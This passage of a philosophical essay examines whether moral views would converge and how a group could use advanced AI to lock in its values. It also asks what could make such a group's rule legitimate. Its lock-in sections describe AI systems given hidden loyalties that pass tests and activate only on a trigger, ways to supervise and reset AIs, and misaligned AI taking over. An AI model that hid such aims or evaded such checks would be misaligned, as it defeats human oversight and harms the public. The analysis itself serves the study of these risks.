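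The same flexibility makes inclusion reversible. In Buchanan and Powell's account, people who face scarcity, disease or hostile outsiders, or believe they do, tend to exclude outsiders again, and a demagogue can convince them of a danger that doesn't exist. People might therefore reach different conclusions when they reflect in safety than when they reflect in fear. A realist can say that fear distorts judgment, but an antirealist has a harder time explaining why the values people reach in safety are their real ones. Even lasting agreement about who counts morally would not settle what is good for them.

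### How much agreement would be enough

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. It calls this demanding standard "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence". The motivation has to be toward whatever is best, not just toward a cause that happens to be good. Someone who helps the poor, but wouldn't change course on learning that something else mattered more, doesn't have it.

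According to the essay, near agreement would not be enough, because only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, meaning that they achieve most of the value possible. A rich and peaceful civilisation might still lose most of that value by creating the wrong kinds of minds or too few of them. Much of the argument depends on that range being narrow. If almost any free and happy future would be nearly as good as the best one, far less agreement is needed and there is less reason to worry.

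People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought thinks this agreement may not last, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants would both make curing malaria a priority, since sick people have less pleasure and fewer satisfied wishes. But with far more powerful technology, the first might redesign life to be unbroken bliss with hardly any wishes, and the second might find such a life nearly worthless.

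People may also agree now because they have reflected so little. The essay compares moral reflection to an at least partly random walk, in which people's views would move further apart the longer they reflected. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Technology could separate people's views further, since some people might remain ordinary humans while others enhanced their brains or lived as software.

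The picture works only if nothing draws the walkers back together. If two people start at the same point and each take 10,000 steps in random directions, they will typically finish about 141 step lengths apart. If with each step they also cover 1 percent of the remaining distance to a shared destination, they will typically finish only about 10 step lengths apart. Even the weak influence that MacAskill grants to good arguments could therefore be enough to bring people's views close together, given enough time. But it would have to draw everyone toward the same destination, and realists and antirealists disagree about whether one exists.

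### Better advice and more money

Bostrom has suggested that philosophy is slow because human brains are bad at it, and that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. Superintelligent AI might do much better. It could settle the factual disputes behind many moral ones, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and point out errors that people would immediately recognise. Forethought expects that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human and let each person run billions of simulated reflections lasting millions of years.

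The essay still doubts that this would lead people to agree. Even advisers who made no mistakes could lead two people to different conclusions if those people began with different values or wanted to reflect in different ways. Many people would also limit what their advisers could question. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and people might likewise tell an AI never to question their religion or the special importance of human beings.

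Others would hear the conclusion and ignore it. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger. They would probably still buy the present. An adviser also could not always explain its reasons in time, just as we could not easily explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest. People do follow experts whose reasoning is beyond them, such as surgeons, but patients already want to be well, whereas an adviser on ultimate values may be asking people to want something else.

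People with wealth on a cosmic scale could meet their own needs with a small fraction of it, so even a weak wish to do good might lead them to spend most of it on doing good. But the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own galaxies as collector's items or to have ever more shrines to oneself.

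### If there are moral truths

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, there is something for everyone to converge on, but people may not want it. If antirealism is true, morality stays closer to what each person wants, but different people have much less reason to reach the same moral views.

Forethought expects that, if moral realism is true, the correct moral view will strike most people as very strange, even alien, because nothing guarantees that independent moral facts will suit human tastes. How people would respond to it depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may protect themselves by not learning the truth, as many of us avoid lectures on how much we should give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act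 is wrong and not care. If so, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, as many of us do after hearing such a lecture.

This half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Realists such as Huemer think our intuitions give us some access to moral truth. If they are right, that truth can't be alien to us in every respect. People can also get used to strange conclusions in stages, so Locke's readers didn't have to accept atheists all at once. A Roman senator would have found a society without slaves bizarre, yet billions of people now live in one and would be horrified by a return to slavery.

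But gradual change takes generations, and the examples we have may be the easy ones, because slaves and women could argue for themselves. The hardest future questions may concern beings that cannot. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude and never complain. The realist half therefore gives us good reason to doubt that knowing the truth would be enough, but no good reason to expect that people would usually reject it.

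One version of realism avoids much of the problem by holding that goodness is a quality we experience directly. If so, having good experiences would tend to persuade us that they are good, and even selfish people might discover the truth while seeking their own enjoyment. The essay takes this view seriously but points out that the best experiences might be possible only for minds so different from ours that we could not have them and still be ourselves.

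### If there are no moral truths

Forethought's discussion of antirealism concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on what the person making the judgment wants. The simplest version quickly rules out convergence, since I want food for myself more than for strangers, and you want it more for yourself. A more careful subjectivist says that what is good depends on what I would want after ideal reflection. We might then agree if there were one objectively correct way to reflect. But someone who doubts that objective moral standards exist has little reason to believe in an objective standard for reflection.

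The essay argues that people who reflect in their own ways will have to settle too many "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor logic can answer for them. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, would have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences no human has ever had. People who also value other things must decide how to weigh pleasure against knowledge or beauty, and whether a second happy galaxy is worth as much as the first. Ways of reflecting also have free parameters, such as how much weight to give an elegant theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

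The philosopher Michael Smith thought that fully rational people, meaning those who had no false beliefs, knew everything relevant and deliberated correctly, would come to share the same desires. He also thought that without such agreement, nobody would have any real reasons for action. People could share these desires and still have different tastes. If I like beer and you like wine, we can still agree that each of us should drink what we like.

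Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, distinguishes tastes from ideals. Tastes are preferences we are happy to set aside if they change. A man who hates spinach would willingly eat it if he came to like it. Ideals are different, since a woman who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she came to enjoy it. For Smith to be right, rational people must agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and must also have the same ideals. Some people treat dressing well as an ideal and others as a taste, and it's hard to see what fact or rule of logic would make either side change their minds. Sobel also thinks it is coherent to say that my projects give reasons to me and not to you.

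A more promising reply is that human beings share a psychology, which rules out most of the values that a mind could have. Almost everyone dislikes pain, loves somebody and wants company. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that many of the people he might become after reflection would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible.

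Forethought answers that this still falls far short, and compares the task to two people picking the same needle out of an enormous haystack. For example, if two people had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would have only a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all of them.

Moral questions are connected, though, which makes agreement more likely. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an online essay, gives the example of two ancient Confucians. Mencius thought human nature was good, and Xunzi thought it was bad. Confucians also believed in improving people through traditional rites. In the essay's reading of Xunzi, someone who trusts the rites to correct people should think people need correcting, while someone who thinks people are naturally good should leave them alone. So only two of the four combinations of views about human nature and the rites make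 sense.

The essay's author suspects that some disagreements would survive any amount of thought, such as whether the joys of life outweigh its suffering or whether it would be better for life not to exist.

Shared psychology would probably lead people to agree that a world of torture chambers is terrible and that one of healthy, friendly people is much better, but it seems far too weak to make them agree on the best possible use of a galaxy. How reassuring this is depends, again, on how narrow a range of futures counts as good.

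### Choosing how to reflect

Reflection might not lead even one person to a single set of values. Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view works well for simple mistakes. For example, Alfred takes his puppy to the park to make it happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop, so we can say he was wrong by his own standards.

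A harder case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. As an altruist, you would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes. It is unclear whether the ideal version of you would read it. A realist can ask whether you were closer to the truth before or after reading it, even if nobody can tell. On the view Carlsmith examines, your values are whatever the right procedure produces, so there is no separate truth to help decide which procedure is right.

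Giving people complete information does not settle whether they would agree. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness but admits they probably aren't conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer some happy puppies, and he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad. There could also be many galaxy Joes with different values, since the order in which a person learns the same facts might affect what they come to care about.

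Letting people's present attitudes decide how they should reflect is risky, because people are torn about this too and can choose badly, for example by picking a method that closes off inquiry before they have learned much. Letting their idealised attitudes decide is circular, because those are the attitudes they would have after reflecting, and we would first have to choose how they reflect. People's approval of the method afterwards doesn't show that it was a good one, since a method that turned them into fanatics about paperclips would also leave them pleased with it.

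Carlsmith accepts that many methods of reflection might lead to similar conclusions, or at least all rule out the worst ones. He concludes that our hypothetical selves are advisers, and that we have to decide how far to trust them. The same difficulty affects schemes that would act on everybody's idealised wishes, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A ruler who promised to act on the conclusions of reflection would still have to choose a method, and that choice might determine much of the result.

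### What a dictator would end up choosing

Forethought describes three possibilities, assuming good conditions for reflection. Beings with different preferences might converge almost not at all. Humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Or a fairly high share of humans, aliens and AIs might come to the same correct view and act on it.

If people's values hardly converge on reflection, even a kind, patient and well-advised dictator could build a future that nearly everyone else would consider a waste after their own reflection. If only humans converge, a human dictator might do well, but an AI in the same position probably would not. If convergence is broad, even an AI with quite different starting values could have a good chance of choosing well.

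Forethought thinks the human-only scenario is the least likely, though many people find it the most natural. Its reason is that shared psychology is too weak to lead everyone to a very narrow target. Agreement would require something outside human nature, such as overwhelmingly good arguments or a goodness that anyone could recognise in experience, and whatever produced it should influence other minds too. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. If we learn that pain is bad by feeling it, a machine that felt nothing might never learn it, however clever it was. And if the target is wider than Forethought assumes, human nature may be enough to lead people to it.

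The essay recommends acting mainly as though convergence were broad, partly because good work can achieve more in that case. It rejects the idea that the main lesson is to seek power for oneself. This advice is about where effort is most useful, and it gives us no extra reason to believe that convergence is broad or to trust a dictator.

Even broad convergence would not make a dictator safe. If 60 percent of people would reach the right view and act on it, a dictator picked at random would still have a 40 percent chance of failing to do so. Dictators are not picked at random, either. People who seize power have often shown that they care about having it, and they tend to surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. They also have reason to fear rivals and coups. If Buchanan and Powell are right about what fear does to moral concern, a dictator who feels threatened is unlikely to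 reflect well.

Forethought concludes that most people are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its possible value, and he now says 5 to 10 percent. Much of the increase comes from the hope that a minority with the right values could bargain with everyone else. A dictatorship would probably exclude that minority from the bargaining. If one person in 100 would reach the right view and act on it, a randomly chosen ruler would have a 1 percent chance of being such a person, while a random group of 500 people would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

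## How a small group could make its choice permanent

Many rulers have wanted to make their society's values permanent, and none has yet succeeded. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years. A future ruler might do better if advanced AI removed the causes that brought earlier ones down.

### Why rulers' choices have not lasted

Rulers die, and their successors often want something else. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her half-sister and successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

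The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is also the great weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. After Stalin and Mao died, their parties kept power but changed course. A totalitarian state could look for heirs who would never question its ideology. But as Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005), as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to those countries' influence or fall behind. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he argues that past totalitarian regimes ended through either succession or defeat in war.

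A dictator's death may matter less than this suggests. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* examined all 79 deaths of dictators in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that they rarely led to a change of regime. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime survived the following year in 87 percent of these cases, compared with 43 percent when dictators left in some other way, such as a coup or a civil war.

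The comparison is a little unfair, since a coup is itself a sign of a regime in trouble. A regime can also outlive its founder's values, as the Soviet one did. But most dictators don't last long enough for old age to matter. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

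Other people usually bring down a regime before anything else does. Some rulers lose power when their own soldiers and police launch a coup or stand aside while others do. Others fall to foreign armies, as the Aztec rulers did after about a century in power. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime without invading it. In Caplan's account, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

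Conditions have also changed in ways that earlier rulers could not have planned for. Farming favoured hierarchy over the rough equality of earlier societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Karnofsky goes through a similar list in *Weak point in "most important century"* and concludes that technology could remove most of the causes on it. Medicine or uploading could end ageing, better surveillance could make a large population easier to control, and a rich enough society could withstand droughts and shortages. He thinks competition between societies is the cause most likely to remain, because advanced societies could still attack one another.

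### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler depends on many people who could refuse to help. Soldiers can decline to shoot, officials can go home, and workers can strike. In Cohen's account of slavery, this kind of resistance made an unjust institution harder to maintain. If AI systems did the fighting, policing and administration, human refusals would matter much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rule with far fewer supporters.

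Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote a 2025 report on this danger, *AI-Enabled Coups*. *Here Are The Pathways*, an online overview of how lock-in could happen, draws on their work and distinguishes open from secret loyalties. A head of state could openly order engineers to build military AI that obeys one person. Or someone with access to an AI system's training could give it a hidden aim that shows only in particular situations. The system would pass its tests and be used across the government. Researchers have already trained language models to have hidden objectives that are hard to detect in normal use.

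A group could also reach this position without a coup. Karnofsky suggests that whoever first automated scientific research might turn a few months' lead into the equivalent of several centuries of technology. A war between great powers might leave one winner. Or people could gradually lose their influence, without anyone planning it, as companies and governments came to need less of their labour.

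AI would make a ruler independent of the public only if it replaced nearly everyone the ruler relies on. If the army's robots still need human mechanics, the mechanics keep some leverage. The group also has to trust its own machines, which could be secretly built to obey someone else.

### Storing and copying a set of values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could preserve values for a million years, which is much harder than staying in power for a lifetime. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They claim only that such an institution is technically feasible, and mostly leave open whether anyone would set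 one up.

A written constitution or other founding text leaves a great deal out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think about gene editing. An institution could instead store a whole mind, such as an upload of a founder or an AI that had discussed odd cases with the founders until it could predict their answers. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

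On a computer, the stored mind would be a long string of ones and zeros, and hardware occasionally gets one wrong. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a particular digit wrong (real hardware is far better than this) and the errors are independent:

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
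| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | about 1 in 2 billion |

The same method protects calculations, and it stays practical because the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion, for example, would roughly double the number of copies. But the method works only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every digit at once, so the institution would spread its copies around the Earth and eventually beyond it.

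### Interpreting and enforcing them

An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values even if its original mind is stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original in storage and waking a fresh copy for each important decision. The copy would learn only what it needed for that decision. The order in which it heard the arguments might affect its answer, so the institution could wake many copies, brief them differently and let them debate or vote.

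Less informed copies would also check more informed ones, which would give the ordinary Carlsmith a veto over galaxy Joe. If a fresh copy heard an honest summary of what a long-running copy now wanted and was sure that this broke a founding rule, the institution could treat the long-running copy as corrupted.

Other AI systems would do the everyday work. The institution could reset them often, test them in simulated crises, make them supervise one another and examine their internal workings for disloyal plans. But tests could miss a disloyal AI that behaved perfectly until it received a signal the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would address this with extra supervision and tools for reading an AI's thoughts, but they admit that it is uncertain how readable future systems will be.

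They are less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, because it could use slow, expensive methods and ban any AI that might outcompete its own. They expect that if people deployed AGI widely without solving the problem, misaligned AI would probably rule the world, and the founders would have preserved nothing.

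Some arguments might keep changing the minds of the copies that heard them. An institution that cared enough about stability could avoid those arguments, or even halt all progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues grant that reflection might lead every institution to similar conclusions, in which case one that kept reflecting could not preserve arbitrary values. But this convergence would not protect the world from rulers who kept everyone, including themselves, from reflecting long enough to reach those conclusions, because they could still preserve any values they chose.

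### Withstanding shocks

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that a natural disaster will destroy humanity, or ruin civilisation beyond recovery, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, a civilisation would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. But an institution run by AI would be hardier than humans. Diseases could not infect it. Asteroids and giant eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, and computers with nuclear power could keep running through that darkness.

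The institution would also have to watch for rebels. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, so having an AI guard one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has become at least six times cheaper every decade, and two more decades at that rate would bring the cost down to about $2,400 a year. Constant surveillance may not be necessary, because the institution might only need to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

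Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years. They are especially confident because a society could do this without economic growth or new technology. But the sun will end most life on Earth within one or two billion years, and a society that stopped developing technology too early could not leave Earth. Setting aside hostile aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and they are fairly confident that the probability is at least 20 percent.

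### Other ways for values to persist

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other ways values could last without an AI constitution. One is for the rulers to live forever. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

People who accepted death could still pass on their values unchanged by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator who designed a population to love the regime would not need secret police. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and are replaced by younger ones with better views. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that designed its children to agree with it would stop that progress, even in a free society.

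People might also redesign themselves. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their horror of some opinion unshakeable. Some of these changes would last because the person would have no reason to undo them, as when someone wants to obey a particular teacher and also wants to keep wanting this.

Concentrated power would also help values persist, since a sole ruling power would have no rivals to force a change. MacAskill thinks the results would probably be especially bad, because people who seek and win that much power are more likely than others to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths.

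The distribution of power could also stay fixed without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one could keep it indefinitely. If each system belonged to whoever reached it first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would control nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress. Sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

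The owners could still trade their stars or give them away, so this outcome may fall short of lock-in, but the first allocation would influence everything that followed. MacAskill prefers to talk about path-dependence because he sees no sharp line between it and lock-in. He also thinks a ruler who could change course but never does is as important a case as one who can't.

### Turning short-term control into lasting control

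A group would not need all these technologies at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure itself for another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket that is fast enough never to fall back.

Twenty such periods would add up to more than ten million years. Whether a government lasted that long would depend on how quickly its risk of falling shrank. If the risk were 5 percent in every period, it would have a 36 percent chance of surviving all twenty, and it would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, it would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

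Many rulers would probably try to make their choice permanent. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Well-meaning people might also try, because leaving the future open could allow fascists to take it over later. Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in can always change its mind, and a few years under a society that wants lock-in could be enough to make that society's choice permanent.

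MacAskill estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how far apart the possible outcomes lie. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 the odds had shifted to about 79 to 21 in favour of either outcome. That would be a large change for one century, but it would still leave much undecided.

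### Doubts about permanence

Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any change. In the other, nobody is in charge, and competition continues until the fittest values become the most common. The difference matters because a central authority strong enough to limit competition, or to make time for a long debate about values, might itself become the power that takes over. Hanson thinks MacAskill overlooked this danger. The complaint applies less to the 2025 essay, which treats competition mainly as unsettling values and concentrated power as preserving them.

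Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and even software degrades. This is a good argument against expecting a digital Stalin to stay the same just because he can't die. It is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues, who rely on resetting AI systems and having them check one another. But software often stops working because everything around it has changed, and resetting a program doesn't fix that.

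A related doubt is whether any institution could foresee everything that might go wrong. Popper's argument that nobody can predict future discoveries applies to dictators too. An institution could prevent discoveries, but it would then be less prepared for surprises from nature. Finnveden and colleagues are themselves unsure about computer security, because a single attack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a divided one. They also note that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, which is a weak basis for predictions about the next trillion. These doubts count heavily against an institution lasting trillions of years, but much less against it lasting a few thousand, which would already be longer than any government has lasted.

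Hanson expects any power that ruled the Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. He may be right, but a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed.

Rivals on Earth are a more immediate problem. Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires most great powers to agree, and he finds it utopian to expect world peace while climate change puts them under growing stress. However, a country far ahead of the others might not need their agreement. MacAskill thinks rapid AI progress could produce such a country, because even a small lead would grow quickly if each advance sped up the next.

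If no country pulled ahead, several powers might each lock in different values. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether these powers would fight until natural selection took over. They might, and that would lead to the kind of evolutionary future Assadi describes. Karnofsky thinks such a future would still be partly predictable, since the most aggressive and hardest-working beings would probably fill the galaxy.

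The rivals could also divide up space by treaty. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their armies' AI systems to obey such a treaty, as long as each could inspect the other's systems. That would end the fighting, but it would leave each government free to permanently set the values of everyone in its own territory.

### How soon this could matter

When MacAskill published the essay in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. In his summary, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI, would begin within ten years. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the earlier dates now deserve more weight.

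Finnveden and colleagues expect that, after AGI arrives, it could take additional time to develop AI stable enough to make permanent institutions possible. But if MacAskill is right about escape velocity, the decisive moment could come before such AI exists, when some group first becomes secure enough to spend the following years developing it.

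## What would give anyone the right to choose for everyone

Suppose a council of 51 people controls the only army that matters and can write the rules under which people will live on Earth and settle space. Nobody can stop it, and its members are well informed and mean well. They clearly have the power to set the world's course, but it is much less clear what could give them the right to do so.

### From direction to legitimacy

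One might argue that the council has no such right because moral change has no built-in direction. This argument leaves out several premises. A fuller version would be:

1. No process would carry the future to the same outcome whoever was in control.
2. The council can carry out its choice and make it last.
3. So the council's values would make an enormous difference to everyone's lives.
4. Nobody may impose such a difference on other people without a right to rule them.
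5. The council has no right to rule everyone.
6. So the council may not choose the future for everyone.

The council would need a right to rule because it would impose its choice, either by force or by leaving people with no alternative. Johannes Gutenberg's printing press changed the lives of nearly everyone born after him, but he didn't need such a right, because he forced nobody to read.

The ban on imposing is a moral principle, so no fact about where history is heading could prove it. Once we accept it, the claim that moral progress has a built-in direction adds little. Suppose every society were bound to reach the same values within 500 years. That would lower the stakes of the council's choice, but it wouldn't give the council the right to choose, because the council would still rule billions of people in the meantime. Similarly, a colonial governor can't justify his rule by saying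 that the country would have built railways without him.

The lack of a built-in direction could seem to support the opposite conclusion. If everything depends on who has control, perhaps good people should make sure they have it.

### Moral truth and the right to rule

Denying that there are moral truths would not by itself give the council a right to choose for everyone. Error theorists think moral judgements are never true. If they are right, imposing a future on people doesn't wrong them, but it also isn't true that the council is entitled to choose. Other antirealists think that wrongness depends on people's attitudes. Most people would strongly object to a council taking over the world, so on this view the takeover could still be wrong.

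People make a similar mistake when they argue that nobody should impose their values because no values are objectively correct. If there are no moral truths, it isn't a moral truth that we should be tolerant. But if antirealism is right, the council can't excuse itself by claiming to impose only what is true independently of anyone's attitudes.

The opposite argument is that if there are moral truths, the people who know them should rule. Plato held a view like this. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out a modern version in which political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats reply that politics is a matter of preference, or that ordinary people know as much as the elite. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the premise that those who know should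 rule.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that people have the right to rule because they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than we do what treatment we need, but the right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund used the example of Catholicism. If knowing best gave people the right to rule, we could decide whether Catholics may rule everyone just by deciding whether their beliefs are correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide that.

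Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. If it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, he argued, it is even more arrogant to do it when you don't. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people, but said his question was not rhetorical, because some bosses are legitimate. A majority therefore has to answer it too.

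Estlund's argument shows that knowledge is not enough to give someone the right to rule, but it leaves open whether a ruler needs knowledge at all. The council still has to connect its knowledge to a right to rule, and theories of legitimacy differ on how it could do so.

### Consent

John Locke thought that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. On this view, the council would need each of the world's eight billion people to agree, and would have no right to rule anyone who refused.

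People would not tacitly agree to the council's rule merely by continuing to live under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons thinks that behaviour counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands that it does, people know how and when to consent, and refusing would not harm them too much. David Hume compared someone living in the country of their birth to a passenger whom others have carried onto a ship, and who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard doesn't show that the passenger accepts the captain's authority. The comparison fits a singleton even better than a country, because people living under a singleton could not emigrate to a place it doesn't rule.

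Thomas Hobbes set a much easier test. He thought that a ruler whom people promise to obey under threat is as legitimate as one they set up by agreement, as long as the ruler protects them. Some promises made under pressure do seem binding, such as a soldier's promise to lay down his arms if the enemy spares him. But Hobbes's test would make almost any tyranny legitimate if it kept its subjects safe, so passing it would count little in the council's favor.

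Locke's test may be too strict. Hardly any government has the consent of everyone it rules, so a strict consent theorist would have to reject Denmark's government along with the council.

### Democratic authorization

The council could ask the world to vote on its plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Other philosophers value democracy because it keeps some citizens from being subordinate to the decisions of others.

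Suppose all eight billion people voted on a plan for humanity's future and 60 percent approved it. In an ordinary democracy the losing side can win the next election, but if the plan were permanent, 3.2 billion people would have lost for good, and people not yet born would have had no vote. A council that controlled the wording, the timing and the news might also get whatever answer it wanted. A vote could therefore do much more to justify a reversible plan than a permanent one.

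Some philosophers judge political systems only by their results. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall think legitimacy depends on how close institutions come to an ideal of equality, so unequal political power is acceptable if it brings society closer to that ideal. The council could pass this test, but only if it produced better results.

The Condorcet jury theorem suggests that a larger group might do better. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has a 51 percent chance of picking it. A majority of the 51 council members would be right about 56 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 voters about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter had a 49 percent chance, the larger group would be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Voters who get their information from the same sources also tend to make the same mistakes. Estlund thinks applying the theorem to democracy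 faces fatal obstacles, so it can't settle whether the council or the public would choose better.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could endorse as reasonable and rational people, whether or not they actually consent. Because reasonable people disagree about religion and the meaning of life, the justification for that power can't depend on one side being right.

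The council could not, for example, defend a plan to fill the galaxy with blissful minds by saying that utilitarianism is true, because many reasonable people reject it. It would have a better case for banning slavery and weapons that could kill everyone. The more of the future it tried to decide, the harder it would be to find reasons everyone could accept.

Estlund has a similar test, which requires a justification to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, but he excludes crazy and vicious ones, such as the belief that one race is entitled to rule the others. Somebody has to decide which views to exclude, though, and a council that decided this itself could dismiss all its critics as unreasonable.

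Estlund uses juries to show how people can have authority without being infallible. A jury's verdict normally binds us even when it is wrong, and a vigilante may not punish someone the jury acquitted, even if the vigilante is right about what happened. Part of the reason is that trials tend to find the truth, and everyone with a qualified point of view can recognise this. Estlund argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to such a system, and that people can't escape its authority by wrongly refusing. He calls this "normative consent".

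The council might claim that refusing its plan would also be wrong. But we know something about how well juries work because they have tried a great many cases. Nobody has ever set the course of a whole world, so outsiders would have no record by which to judge the council.

Mulligan objects that Estlund's argument against rule by experts would also exclude democracy and every other plausible system, since some reasonable people object to each of them. He thinks the solution is a better definition of a reasonable objection. If he is right, an objection from a reasonable person isn't enough to disqualify the council. The council might still be disqualified under a better definition, because its critics could object that they have no say and no way to remove it, which is a more serious complaint than having lost a vote.

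### Helping people act on their own reasons

Joseph Raz thought authority is normally justified when it serves the people subject to it. In his view, a ruler has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following the ruler's orders than by relying on your own judgement. For example, you already have reason to pay a fair share towards public goods, but you can't work out a fair and efficient tax system by yourself.

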